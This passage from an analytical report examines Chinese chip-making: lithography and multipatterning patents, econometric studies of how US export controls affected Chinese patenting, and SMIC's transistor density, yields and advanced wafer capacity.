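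Fang and colleagues also found that Chinese AI inventors relied more on recent American technology than American inventors did on Chinese technology. This is compatible with Chen and Esposito's result, because Fang and colleagues traced citations between AI patents, while Chen and Esposito traced phrases from scientific papers. Chinese inventors may have plenty of domestic science to draw on and still follow American companies' products closely.

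### EUV patents and working machines

Lithography makes it hard to infer chip-making ability from patents, because Chinese companies have patented advanced methods while their factories still depend on foreign machines. Huawei applied for a patent on an EUV scanner in 2021, judging by the application number, and the filing became public in November 2022. It covers a 13.5-nanometre light source, mirrors that direct the light and systems that control exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei EUV Scanner Patent Suggests Sub-7nm Chips for China*. SMEE, a state-backed lithography company in Shanghai, applied for a patent on an EUV light source and lithography equipment in March 2023. The application was still under review in September 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*.

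Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype, in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that Chinese EUV equipment was still in development, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

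The machines SMEE sells are far simpler than the one in its patent application. In November 2026 it displayed a model of a lithography platform that uses two older kinds of ultraviolet light, i-line and KrF. KrF light has a wavelength of 248 nanometres, about 18 times that of EUV. SMEE says its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*.

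Immersion DUV machines fall between these. They print through a layer of water, and SMIC needs them for its advanced chips. A state-owned company, Aishengna, has taken over teams from SMEE and from an affiliate of the toolmaker SiCarrier to build them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by July 2026, and factories were starting to test them for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

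Much work can remain after someone has described a machine, as the example of the EUV light source shows. In autumn 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex presented one with an output of just over 15 watts. Early models in ASML's NXE:3400 series had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure its light where it is produced, before the mirrors absorb some of it. The company needs another three to five years to commercialise its source.

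### Patents on multipatterning

Chinese patents on DUV multipatterning are closer to what factories do. The main technique, self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), turns each printed line into four. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines, leaving two thinner lines of film in place of each. Repeating the process doubles the number again. An immersion machine that prints lines with a spacing, or pitch, of 76 nanometres can therefore produce a pattern with a pitch of 19 nanometres.

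SiCarrier, which works closely with Huawei, has patented a variation. The semiconductor researcher Frederick Chen explains in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* that the factory cuts the first set of thin lines before adding the second coating. It then fills the remaining gaps and uses another mask to mark where the circuit lines should break. This takes only three masks for a pitch of 28 nanometres, which Chen expects of a 5-nanometre-class chip.

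TechCentral reported that SiCarrier received this patent in late 2023. But the number of the document Chen analyses, CN117080054A, ends in "A", which China uses for published applications, so the patent office may only have published the application by then, not granted the patent. News reports often don't distinguish between the two.

In June 2022, Huawei applied for a patent on a way to make 2-nanometre-class metal lines with DUV alone, according to Li's *Huawei patent reveals DUV method to replicate 2nm-class chipmaking without EUV*. The application, which became public in late 2025, describes a pitch of 21 nanometres. Notebookcheck reported that at about the same time, Huawei released its first 5-nanometre-class phone chip, the Kirin 9030, which SMIC made on its newest process. Three years after the filing, China's best production process was still well short of what Huawei had described.

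These patents did indicate where Chinese chip-making was heading. A SiCarrier patent described a way to make 5-nanometre-class chips without EUV, and about two years later SMIC was producing such chips, though there is no public evidence that it used SiCarrier's method. According to TechCentral, Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights judged quadruple patterning good enough to make 5-nanometre chips but thought China would need EUV in the long run.

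Companies also patent options they may never use. In May 2026 Huawei announced what it calls the Tau Scaling Law, as Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported. It plans to improve chips mainly by shortening the time signals take to travel, with less emphasis on shrinking transistors. Huawei hopes this approach will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. If it succeeds, it may have less use for its 21-nanometre lines.

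Knowing a method or owning the patent on it is easier than using it to make chips in volume. An American patent described the basic form of SAQP in 1994 and has since expired, so any chipmaker may use it. Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV* recounts that Intel had trouble when it tried to use the technique in volume production of 10-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC and Huawei could use quadruple patterning for China-made 5nm chips* calls it a major reason for the failure of Intel's first 10-nanometre process. Intel had these problems despite having decades of experience and being able to buy any equipment on the market.

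### Know-how and trade secrets

A patent must explain how to carry out an invention, but not how to do so profitably. A factory still has to find the right temperatures, gas pressures and etching times for its machines, and adjust them as the machines drift. When rumours spread in 2024 that Chinese DUV machines could make chips at 8 nanometres and below, experts replied that yield was what mattered, according to TrendForce's *Breakthrough in China's Domestic DUV Equipment to 8nm?* (2024).

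Two factories could own the same patents and still differ widely in how many working chips they make, because small differences in execution compound over many manufacturing steps. Suppose that a chip takes 1,000 steps. If each step ruins one die in a thousand, only 0.999^1000, or 37%, of the dies survive. If each step ruins one in ten thousand, 90% survive.

Companies have good reasons not to patent this kind of manufacturing knowledge. A patent reveals the invention to competitors and eventually expires, while a trade secret lasts as long as the company can keep it. A patent is also hard to enforce if nobody can see the copying, and an etching recipe used in a rival's factory may leave no trace in the finished chip.

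Some useful knowledge would not qualify for a patent. SMIC applied in October 2024 for a patent on a process that combines quadruple patterning in some areas of a chip with simpler double patterning in others. Chen points out in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* (chentfred) that SMIC could achieve the same result with a less complicated process, but that this process would be too mundane to patent. A patent count would therefore miss the process that a factory might prefer, while including the more complicated one.

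The Shenzhen prototype shows that much of this knowledge comes from people and equipment rather than patents. ASML's patents are public, but the Chinese team still recruited former ASML engineers and took components from old ASML machines, according to Jacobs. It also used parts from second-hand Nikon and Canon equipment. Even so, it struggled to match the mirrors that Germany's Carl Zeiss makes for ASML, which take months to produce and align.

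Patents on a chip-making method also don't secure the materials it needs. SiCarrier's patented patterning method needs the light-sensitive film used in immersion lithography. Chinese suppliers provide less than 1% of that film, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

Secrecy can also make China look weaker than it is. In 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the Shenzhen team had already finished its prototype. Published patent applications had shown since 2022 that Huawei was interested in EUV, but not that a machine existed.

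## How US export controls have affected Chinese patenting

Most of the applications behind China's 42% rise in semiconductor patent applications in the year to March 2024 were probably filed before the broad US chip controls of October 2022, although commentators often explain the rise as a response to them. Mathys & Squire probably counted applications published that year, most of which had been filed about 18 months earlier, between October 2021 and September 2022. Earlier controls on Huawei and SMIC could still have contributed to the rise, but so could state funding or ordinary growth in the industry, and the national total doesn't show how much each contributed.

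Economists have tried to isolate the effect by comparing Chinese companies that lost access to US goods or technology with similar companies that did not. Patenting rose sharply after a 2007 US rule. Some studies of the Entity List, the US register of restricted companies, found that patenting rose, while others found that it fell.

### Comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned companies

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, as Huawei's research and development (R&D) spending shows. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that this spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year the US added Huawei to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. That 23% increase was smaller than the 70% increase in the three years to 2018. The sanctions may have spurred Huawei to spend more, or its spending might have grown even faster without them.

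The usual solution is a method called difference-in-differences, which uses unsanctioned companies to estimate what sanctioned ones would have done anyway. Suppose sanctioned companies file an average of 50 applications a year before the sanctions and 60 afterwards, while similar unsanctioned companies go from 50 to 70:

effect = (60 − 50) − (70 − 50) = −10.

The sanctioned companies file more than before, but 10 fewer than they probably would have without sanctions.

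This reasoning holds only if both groups would have grown at the same pace without the sanctions. Hayakawa and Yang found that companies with higher output per worker and larger subsidies were more likely to be put on the Entity List. Researchers therefore match sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones and check that the two groups followed the same trend before the sanctions.

### The 2007 rule on military end uses

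In June 2007 the United States began requiring licences for certain exports if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

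Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. R&D spending rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Applications related to the controlled products rose most, by 65.1%, but the companies also patented more in other fields. The 41.3% is an average over several years and many industries, so it does not measure the same thing as the 42% rise in semiconductor applications.

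Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361%, with no significant change in other fields. The increase was only 0.07 applications per company per year, which implies a rise from about two applications per 100 companies to about nine. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014 and assumed that the same companies had been suppliers earlier. Some may instead have become suppliers later, because of what they had invented since 2007.

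The count also includes utility models, but grants of invention patents rose too, so the increase did not consist only of minor or copied designs. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the rise in patenting remained statistically significant, but the rise in R&D spending did not. In a separate check on a smaller sample, the rise in total applications was no longer significant, but the rise in applications related to controlled products still was. The evidence of an increase is therefore strongest for applications related to controlled products.

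### The Entity List and lost American collaborators

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite effect for companies on the Entity List. They identified 182 sanctioned Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database and studied those that the United States added to the list between 2013 and 2019. They compared each with unsanctioned companies in the same sector with a similar patenting history. They counted each invention once and excluded utility models.

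Using a comparison group, Cao and colleagues estimate that sanctioned companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than they would have without sanctions. Weighted by citations, the drop was 14.0%, which suggests that patent quality fell too.

Patenting by sanctioned companies appears to have fallen mainly because they lost American co-inventors. Between 2002 and 2012, US inventors contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents in the American, European and international systems. After the sanctions, the targeted companies worked with fewer US inventors, and the fall in patenting came from companies that had worked with Americans before. Companies without such ties filed more patents after the sanctions, mainly because they filed in more years. Secrecy alone would not explain why only companies with American partners cut back, though a sanctioned company might also file less to hide its work.

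Patenting fell less at sanctioned companies that were in the top tenth of their industry by existing patents, or in sectors where China was already close to the United States. But their international filings fell just as much as other companies', perhaps because a company that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to pay for foreign patents. The 2024 version of the paper reported a shift towards inventors in Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies, but this finding largely disappeared in the 2025 revision.

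*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether patent filing between the two countries fell more broadly. It covers patent applications that Americans filed in China and Chinese applicants filed in the United States from 2015 to 2020, in about 39,000 narrow fields. After the first US tariffs of January 2018, American filings in China were only about 5% lower, and Chinese filings in the United States barely changed.

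Yang and colleagues then used an algorithm to group the fields by how much filings had changed. In the worst-affected group, about a tenth of all fields, they reported that American filings in China fell by 66% and Chinese filings in the United States by 45%. These figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so the actual falls were closer to 48% and 36%. The algorithm selected these fields because filings had fallen in them, and it found another group where filings had risen by a similar amount on the same scale. When Yang and colleagues compared filings in the worst-affected fields with filings from or to other places, the estimated fall in American filings ranged from 12% to 90%, depending on the statistical model. The study supports a break in some fields, but gives little evidence of how large it was or how much export controls contributed.

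### More applications from stock-market companies

Several studies of the Entity List contradict Cao and colleagues. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that sanctions stimulated innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found more patent applications and R&D, mainly among companies with strong competitors and high input costs. The preliminary paper *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) reported increases among sanctioned companies, their Chinese suppliers and unsanctioned companies that imported the same products.

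*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers invention patents from 2,891 manufacturers listed on China's stock exchanges. Sanctioned companies filed more applications, but a smaller share won quick approval, which the study uses as a sign of lower quality. This measure is imperfect because complex inventions may also take longer to examine. The fall in quality came mostly from state-owned companies and from fields that Chinese industrial policy did not favour.

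A higher ratio of R&D to assets doesn't necessarily mean more research either. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in sanctioned companies' R&D spending, while their assets fell by about 6% in the first year. A company that spends 6 million yuan on R&D and has 100 million in assets has a ratio of 6%. If its assets fall to 94 million, the ratio rises to 6.4% even though it does no more research. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that falling assets explain some of the earlier positive findings. However, the fall in assets was not significant under a second statistical method, which makes their own result less firm.

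Yu, Wang and Zhang found in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* that export controls reduced innovation at first, as companies lost high-quality imports and overseas business, but led companies to invest more in their own R&D in the long run.

| Study | Companies affected | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | 2000–2013 | Patents up 41.3%, R&D up 49.1% |
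| Cao and colleagues | Companies added to the Entity List in 2013–2019 | Patents filed after 2006 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Anwar and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List | 1997–2021 | Innovation up |
| Yu and colleagues | Stock-market companies | 2010–2017 | Innovation down at first, R&D up later |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stock-market companies | 2017–2022 | Patents and R&D up |
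| Hayakawa and Yang | Stock-market companies | 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Stock-market manufacturers | 2015–2023 | Patents up, quality down |

### Explaining the disagreement

The 2007 rule mainly cut off goods and probably left most companies free to keep working with American inventors. The Entity List, by contrast, names particular companies, which makes any dealings with them riskier. A company that loses access to a component but keeps its research partners has a reason to invent a replacement and the people to do it. If it loses the partners too, it may have the same reason to invent a replacement but be less able to do so.

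A company also has less need to invent when it can buy a substitute. The importers that Liu and colleagues studied could not fully replace American goods with goods from elsewhere. Chinese chip factories seem to have had more choice after 2022. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, estimates that the US controls introduced between 2020 and 2023 cut American chip exports to China by 21% but raised other countries' exports of chip-making equipment to China by an average of 66.2%. Exports from the European Union rose by 139% and from Japan by 65%.

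The working paper does not measure patents, and its customs categories are too broad to show whether the imported machines could replace the restricted ones. But a factory that can buy a Japanese etching machine has less need for a new Chinese one. Fear of future controls, however, can increase demand for Chinese chips. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Chinese buyers of older kinds of chips are switching to domestic suppliers partly as a hedge, which gives those suppliers more reason to invest.

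The studies agree more on which companies cope well. After the 2007 rule, patenting rose more among companies that had applied for patents before, and under the Entity List, companies with many patents lost less. Experience seems to help a company replace what it has lost, though it may simply make the company better at filing applications.

Government support could explain why patent applications rise while quality falls. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to sanctioned companies rose by about 23%, and that the increase went to those unlikely to get a US licence. A state-owned company may file weak patents to show officials that it is responding to the sanctions. But after the 2007 rule, private companies drove the increase in applications and invention patent grants rose too, which looks more like real invention.

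The estimates depend on the comparison group too. Cao and colleagues found that unsanctioned companies in the same technology fields also patented slightly less, while Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that unsanctioned importers of the same products patented more. If sanctions change how much the comparison companies patent, the difference between the groups does not measure the full effect, so none of these estimates can give the effect on China's total patenting.

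### Applying the findings to advanced chips

The response of Chinese suppliers to the 2007 rule is probably the most relevant to the chip controls. Electrical machinery, the customs group that includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest groups of controlled products, and suppliers directed their patenting at the goods the United States had restricted. SiCarrier's and Huawei's patents on making advanced chips without EUV fit the same pattern, although both companies might have worked on these methods without the controls.

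The size of the 2007 effect is much less likely to carry over. Liu and colleagues averaged across many products, most of them far easier to make than an EUV machine, and did not test whether the new patents led to lasting productivity gains. The newer chip controls also cover foreign goods made with US technology, which rules out some alternatives that were legal in 2007. This gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to invent, but also deprives them of tools they would need to test and produce their inventions.

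The loss of American collaborators may matter less now than it did for the companies that Cao and colleagues studied, all of which the United States had sanctioned by 2019. Chen and Esposito found that Chinese papers have since overtaken American ones as a source of the scientific ideas in Chinese patents. But reading papers can't replace working with experienced engineers, especially in chip-making, where much of the knowledge is unpublished. The October 2022 rule also required Americans to obtain licences for some work in China's semiconductor industry, so companies that aren't on the Entity List can now lose American collaborators too.

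Most of the studies offer little evidence about Huawei, the company that matters most for Chinese accelerators. Huawei is not publicly listed, so studies of listed companies leave it out. Cao and colleagues' sample probably includes it, but the average across sanctioned companies can fall even if Huawei files more patents.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls on Chinese chip patents. Patent applications from the first two years after the rule are now public, so the data for such a study now exist. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that the US government added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and late June 2026, after making additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

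Even where patenting rises, a sanctioned company may have fewer resources to turn its inventions into products, for example by building a new production line. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial data from 2012 to 2024 on private and publicly traded companies. It estimated that being added to the Entity List reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect solvency. The fall in assets is much larger than the 6% that Hayakawa and Yang estimated, perhaps because the 2026 study followed companies for longer and included private ones.

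### Chip companies outside China

Leading American and allied chip companies show no clear sign of harm to their research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 companies, comparing the two years before each set of controls with the two years after. After the US added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, R&D spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies, while patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, R&D spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others, but too few patent applications were public at the time of the study to compare filings.

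Much of the gap after 2022 probably comes from the AI boom, because the companies that could no longer sell their best chips to China also had the most AI customers elsewhere. CSIS chose its companies from a chip-stock index as it stood in September 2024, so the sample left out any company that had lost enough business to drop out of the index.

Research on a wider range of suppliers is less reassuring. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the patents of US companies that had supplied sanctioned Chinese customers lost value and drew fewer citations. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, found that affected US suppliers lost revenue, profitability and bank credit, and did not find new buyers. Cao and colleagues found no overall fall in patenting among US companies in the affected fields, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed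 fewer patents.

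## Making advanced logic chips in China: process, yield and wafer capacity

SMIC makes chips about half as dense as the ones TSMC can make for Nvidia, and its reliance on multipatterning slows production and lowers yield. Estimates of China's advanced wafer capacity at the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 a month.

### Printing one layer in several passes

The light and lens of a lithography machine limit how close together it can print lines. The smallest pitch, or distance from one line to the next, that it can print in a single exposure is

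pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.27, close to the practical limit, its smallest pitch is about 77 nanometres. The lowest wiring layer in N+3, SMIC's newest process, has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. An EUV machine can print such lines in one exposure.

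With DUV, a factory can halve the pitch by splitting the lines of one layer between two masks, the plates that carry the pattern. It covers the wafer with a hard film and then a light-sensitive one, exposes every second line, and etches those lines into the hard film. Then it applies fresh light-sensitive film, exposes the remaining lines and etches those too. The hard film now holds the full pattern and serves as a stencil for etching the layer beneath. If the second exposure lands 3 nanometres to one side, half the gaps are 3 nanometres too narrow and the other half 3 nanometres too wide.

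Self-aligned patterning, the technique in SiCarrier's patents, avoids this problem because the thickness of a deposited film sets the spacing. One round gives a pitch of about 38 nanometres, which is too coarse for N+3, so SMIC needs two rounds, as Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026) explains. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 and inferred from microscope images that SMIC also uses two rounds for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors. The two rounds turn a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nanometres into a grid of about 32 nanometres.

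The factory then has to cut the lines in chosen places, which takes more masks and exposures. Each cut must hit its own line and miss the neighbours 32 nanometres away. Placement errors become harder to control as multipatterning becomes more aggressive, according to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

### What the extra passes cost

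Every extra exposure takes up time on a lithography machine. Suppose a machine can make 100,000 exposures a month. It can process 5,000 wafers if each needs 20 exposures, but only 2,500 if each needs 40. The extra exposures also take up time on the machines that deposit material, etch it and inspect the wafers.

JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC needs about six months to turn a bare wafer into finished 7-nanometre-class chips, roughly twice as long as TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process also used only DUV, so multipatterning can't fully explain the difference. SMIC may have too few of the best lithography machines, or slower and less automated factories. Packaging takes another two months, so a wafer started in December 2026 would become a working accelerator in about August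 2027. Long production times also slow improvement, since engineers may wait months to learn whether a change has raised the yield.

Few figures for SMIC's costs are public, but chipmakers that can buy EUV machines have found EUV cheaper than multipatterning for some layers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributes part of the growth in lithography for memory chips to customers replacing multipatterning with a single, cheaper EUV exposure, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

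Multipatterning has also left visible flaws in SMIC's chips. Huxiu reports that the narrow trenches holding the lowest layer of wiring have sloping walls, and that the lining separating the metal from its surroundings collects at the bottom. This leaves less room for metal, which probably increases the wires' electrical resistance. 3DTested reports that Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges", mainly because its wires are so close together.

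### Transistor density

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia's Rubin accelerators will use, fits about 224 million. At those densities, a 400 mm² die from SMIC holds about 45 billion transistors and one from TSMC holds about 90 billion, so SMIC would need a die of about 800 mm² to match TSMC's.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, although news reports often call it a 5-nanometre-class process. Its transistor density supports TechInsights' classification. N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process with 108 million transistors per square millimetre, but much less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which has about 138 million.

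Comparing processes by a single dimension can make SMIC look more advanced than it is. Intel's newest process, 18A, is denser than SMIC's N+3, even though 18A's minimum wire pitch is larger, at 36 nanometres. Intel could space out the wires on the front of the wafer because it moved the wires that deliver power to the back.

SMIC increased transistor density partly by changing the layout, such as by placing a transistor's electrical contact directly above its active area. Ahmad and Wagner found that these changes did not close the gap in energy efficiency. Huawei's fastest phone core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt. The difference comes partly from the design of the cores and partly from TSMC's newer processes, which Apple uses. A data centre with thousands of accelerators needs more electricity and cooling when its chips are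 less efficient.

SMIC could raise its transistor density to about 138 million per square millimetre with a future process, N+4, and to about 164 million with N+5, according to Huxiu. N+4 would need quadruple patterning in more of the wiring layers. N+5 would need electrical contacts on the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer and adding several new production steps. Epoch AI expects Huawei to move its accelerators to N+4 in late 2028, when TSMC's best process will probably still be about twice as dense.

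### Yield and the size of a die

A simple formula shows how steeply yield falls as dies get larger. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies with none is

Y = exp(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area.

Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 mm², or 1.37 cm², and assumes that 70% of these dies work. The defect density is then

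D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm².

At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die has a yield of exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%, and a 400 mm² die about 35%. The table also lists the number of whole dies that fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
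| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the largest printable die | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

This probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its main accelerator of 2026. Its predecessor, the 910C, used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC made many of those dies. The 950 uses two of about 400 mm² each and depends much more on SMIC. At the yields in the table, one wafer provides enough working logic dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 contains 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies produces about twice as much working silicon as a wafer of 910C dies.

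The formula somewhat understates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so one die often has several while its neighbours have none. Accelerators also have many identical cores, so a company can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The 70% figure is also an assumption, and the Kirin 9020 uses an older SMIC process than the Ascend 950.

Lowering defect density raises yield most for the largest dies. If SMIC halved its defects to 0.13 per cm², the phone chip's yield would rise from 70% to 84%, and the 800 mm² die's yield would nearly triple, from 12% to 35%.

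Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into each unit of area without finer printing. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with the technique, released in October 2026, is 54% denser than the one before. But a stack works only if both dies do. If the factory bonds dies without testing them first, about half of the stacks of 137 mm² dies work (0.70²), but fewer than 2% of the stacks of 800 mm² dies do (0.12²). The factory can avoid most of that loss by bonding only dies that have passed a test, though it must then place each one separately. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its accelerators until 2030.

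### Reported yields

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. At the low end, MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) reports a rumour that only 30% of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work. Tom's Hardware describes a forecast that assumes a yield below 50% for Ascend dies. Epoch AI's 70% yield figure is for a much smaller phone chip.

These numbers mean little without the size of the die. The rumoured 30% yield is about what the formula gives for a 460 mm² die at Epoch AI's defect density, so it could be compatible with a 70% yield for phone chips. It can't be the yield for phone chips. If only 30% of the 107 mm² dies in Huawei's 2023 phone worked, fewer than one Ascend 910C die in 1,000 would work at the same defect density, and SMIC could not have made the large numbers of Ascend dies that analysts attribute to it. A 50% yield for the 910C die would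 imply an 87% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* states only the undisputed point that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does with similar processes.

### Estimates of advanced wafer capacity

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest detailed estimate of SMIC's capacity. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts capacity for 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, and calls its figures conservative. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei puts output for all of China much lower, at fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Çin, iki yıl içerisinde gelişmiş çip üretimini 5 kat arttırabilir* lists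 figures from the bank UBS, which cover a wider range of processes.

| Source of estimate | Processes covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei | China, 7 nm and 5 nm | – | Under 20,000 in February | Target of 100,000 by 2027 or early 2028 |
| UBS | China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 | Target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |

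The UBS total should be the largest because it includes less advanced chips, but for 2025 and 2026 it is no higher than the SemiAnalysis total. Part of the difference between the sources may come from SemiAnalysis estimating capacity while Nikkei reports output. A factory that could start 45,000 wafers if it had every machine it needed may start far fewer. Some of the equipment SMIC has bought is standing idle. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not yet have the supporting equipment to form production lines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

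The lower figure can be checked against estimates of chip demand. JP Morgan expects Huawei and Cambricon together to receive the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.2 million dies of 700 mm² from Chinese factories in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At Epoch AI's defect density, that would take about 8,000 wafers a month. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it needs 40 million phone chips a year, they would take roughly another 10,000 wafers a month, bringing the total to about 18,000, close to Nikkei's figure.

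If SMIC had capacity for 60,000 wafers a month, it would have plenty to spare at these yields. Patel and colleagues accept this and argue that memory, not logic, limits Huawei's output. But Liang and Li describe 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's capacity, and Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that it was still limited and growing slowly, largely because SMIC has trouble buying high-end tools. The lower estimates fit this shortage better. The higher ones could still be right if SMIC's yields are much worse than Epoch AI assumes, because SMIC would then need far more wafers to make the same number of chips.

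Forecasts of Ascend dies differ even more. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would receive over 5 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave it half its capacity, even with a yield below 50%. If SMIC's capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, half of it is 90,000 wafers a quarter, enough for about 7.2 million dies of 665 mm². More than 5 million working dies would require a yield of about 70%. The figure makes more sense as a total for all of 2026, which would require a yield of about 20%.

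Huawei's smaller dies greatly reduce the number of wafers it needs. At the yields in the earlier table, making a million 910Cs a year takes about 11,800 wafers a month, while making a million Ascend 950s takes about 3,300. This makes memory more likely to limit Huawei's production, even if other Chinese designers can't get enough wafers.

The targets for 2027 and 2028 look ambitious. Going from under 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 means adding more than 80,000. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 across all its processes in 2026, many of them for older kinds of chips. At that pace, meeting the target Nikkei reported would take about two years of SMIC's entire expansion, although Huawei's factories and Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, could add capacity. Nikkei also reported a plan to add a further 500,000 wafers a month by 2030.

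### Older chips

China has far more capacity for mature chips, the older and simpler kinds that control cars, appliances and power supplies, than for advanced ones. CSIS found that China has about half of the world's mature capacity, and that this capacity grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025.

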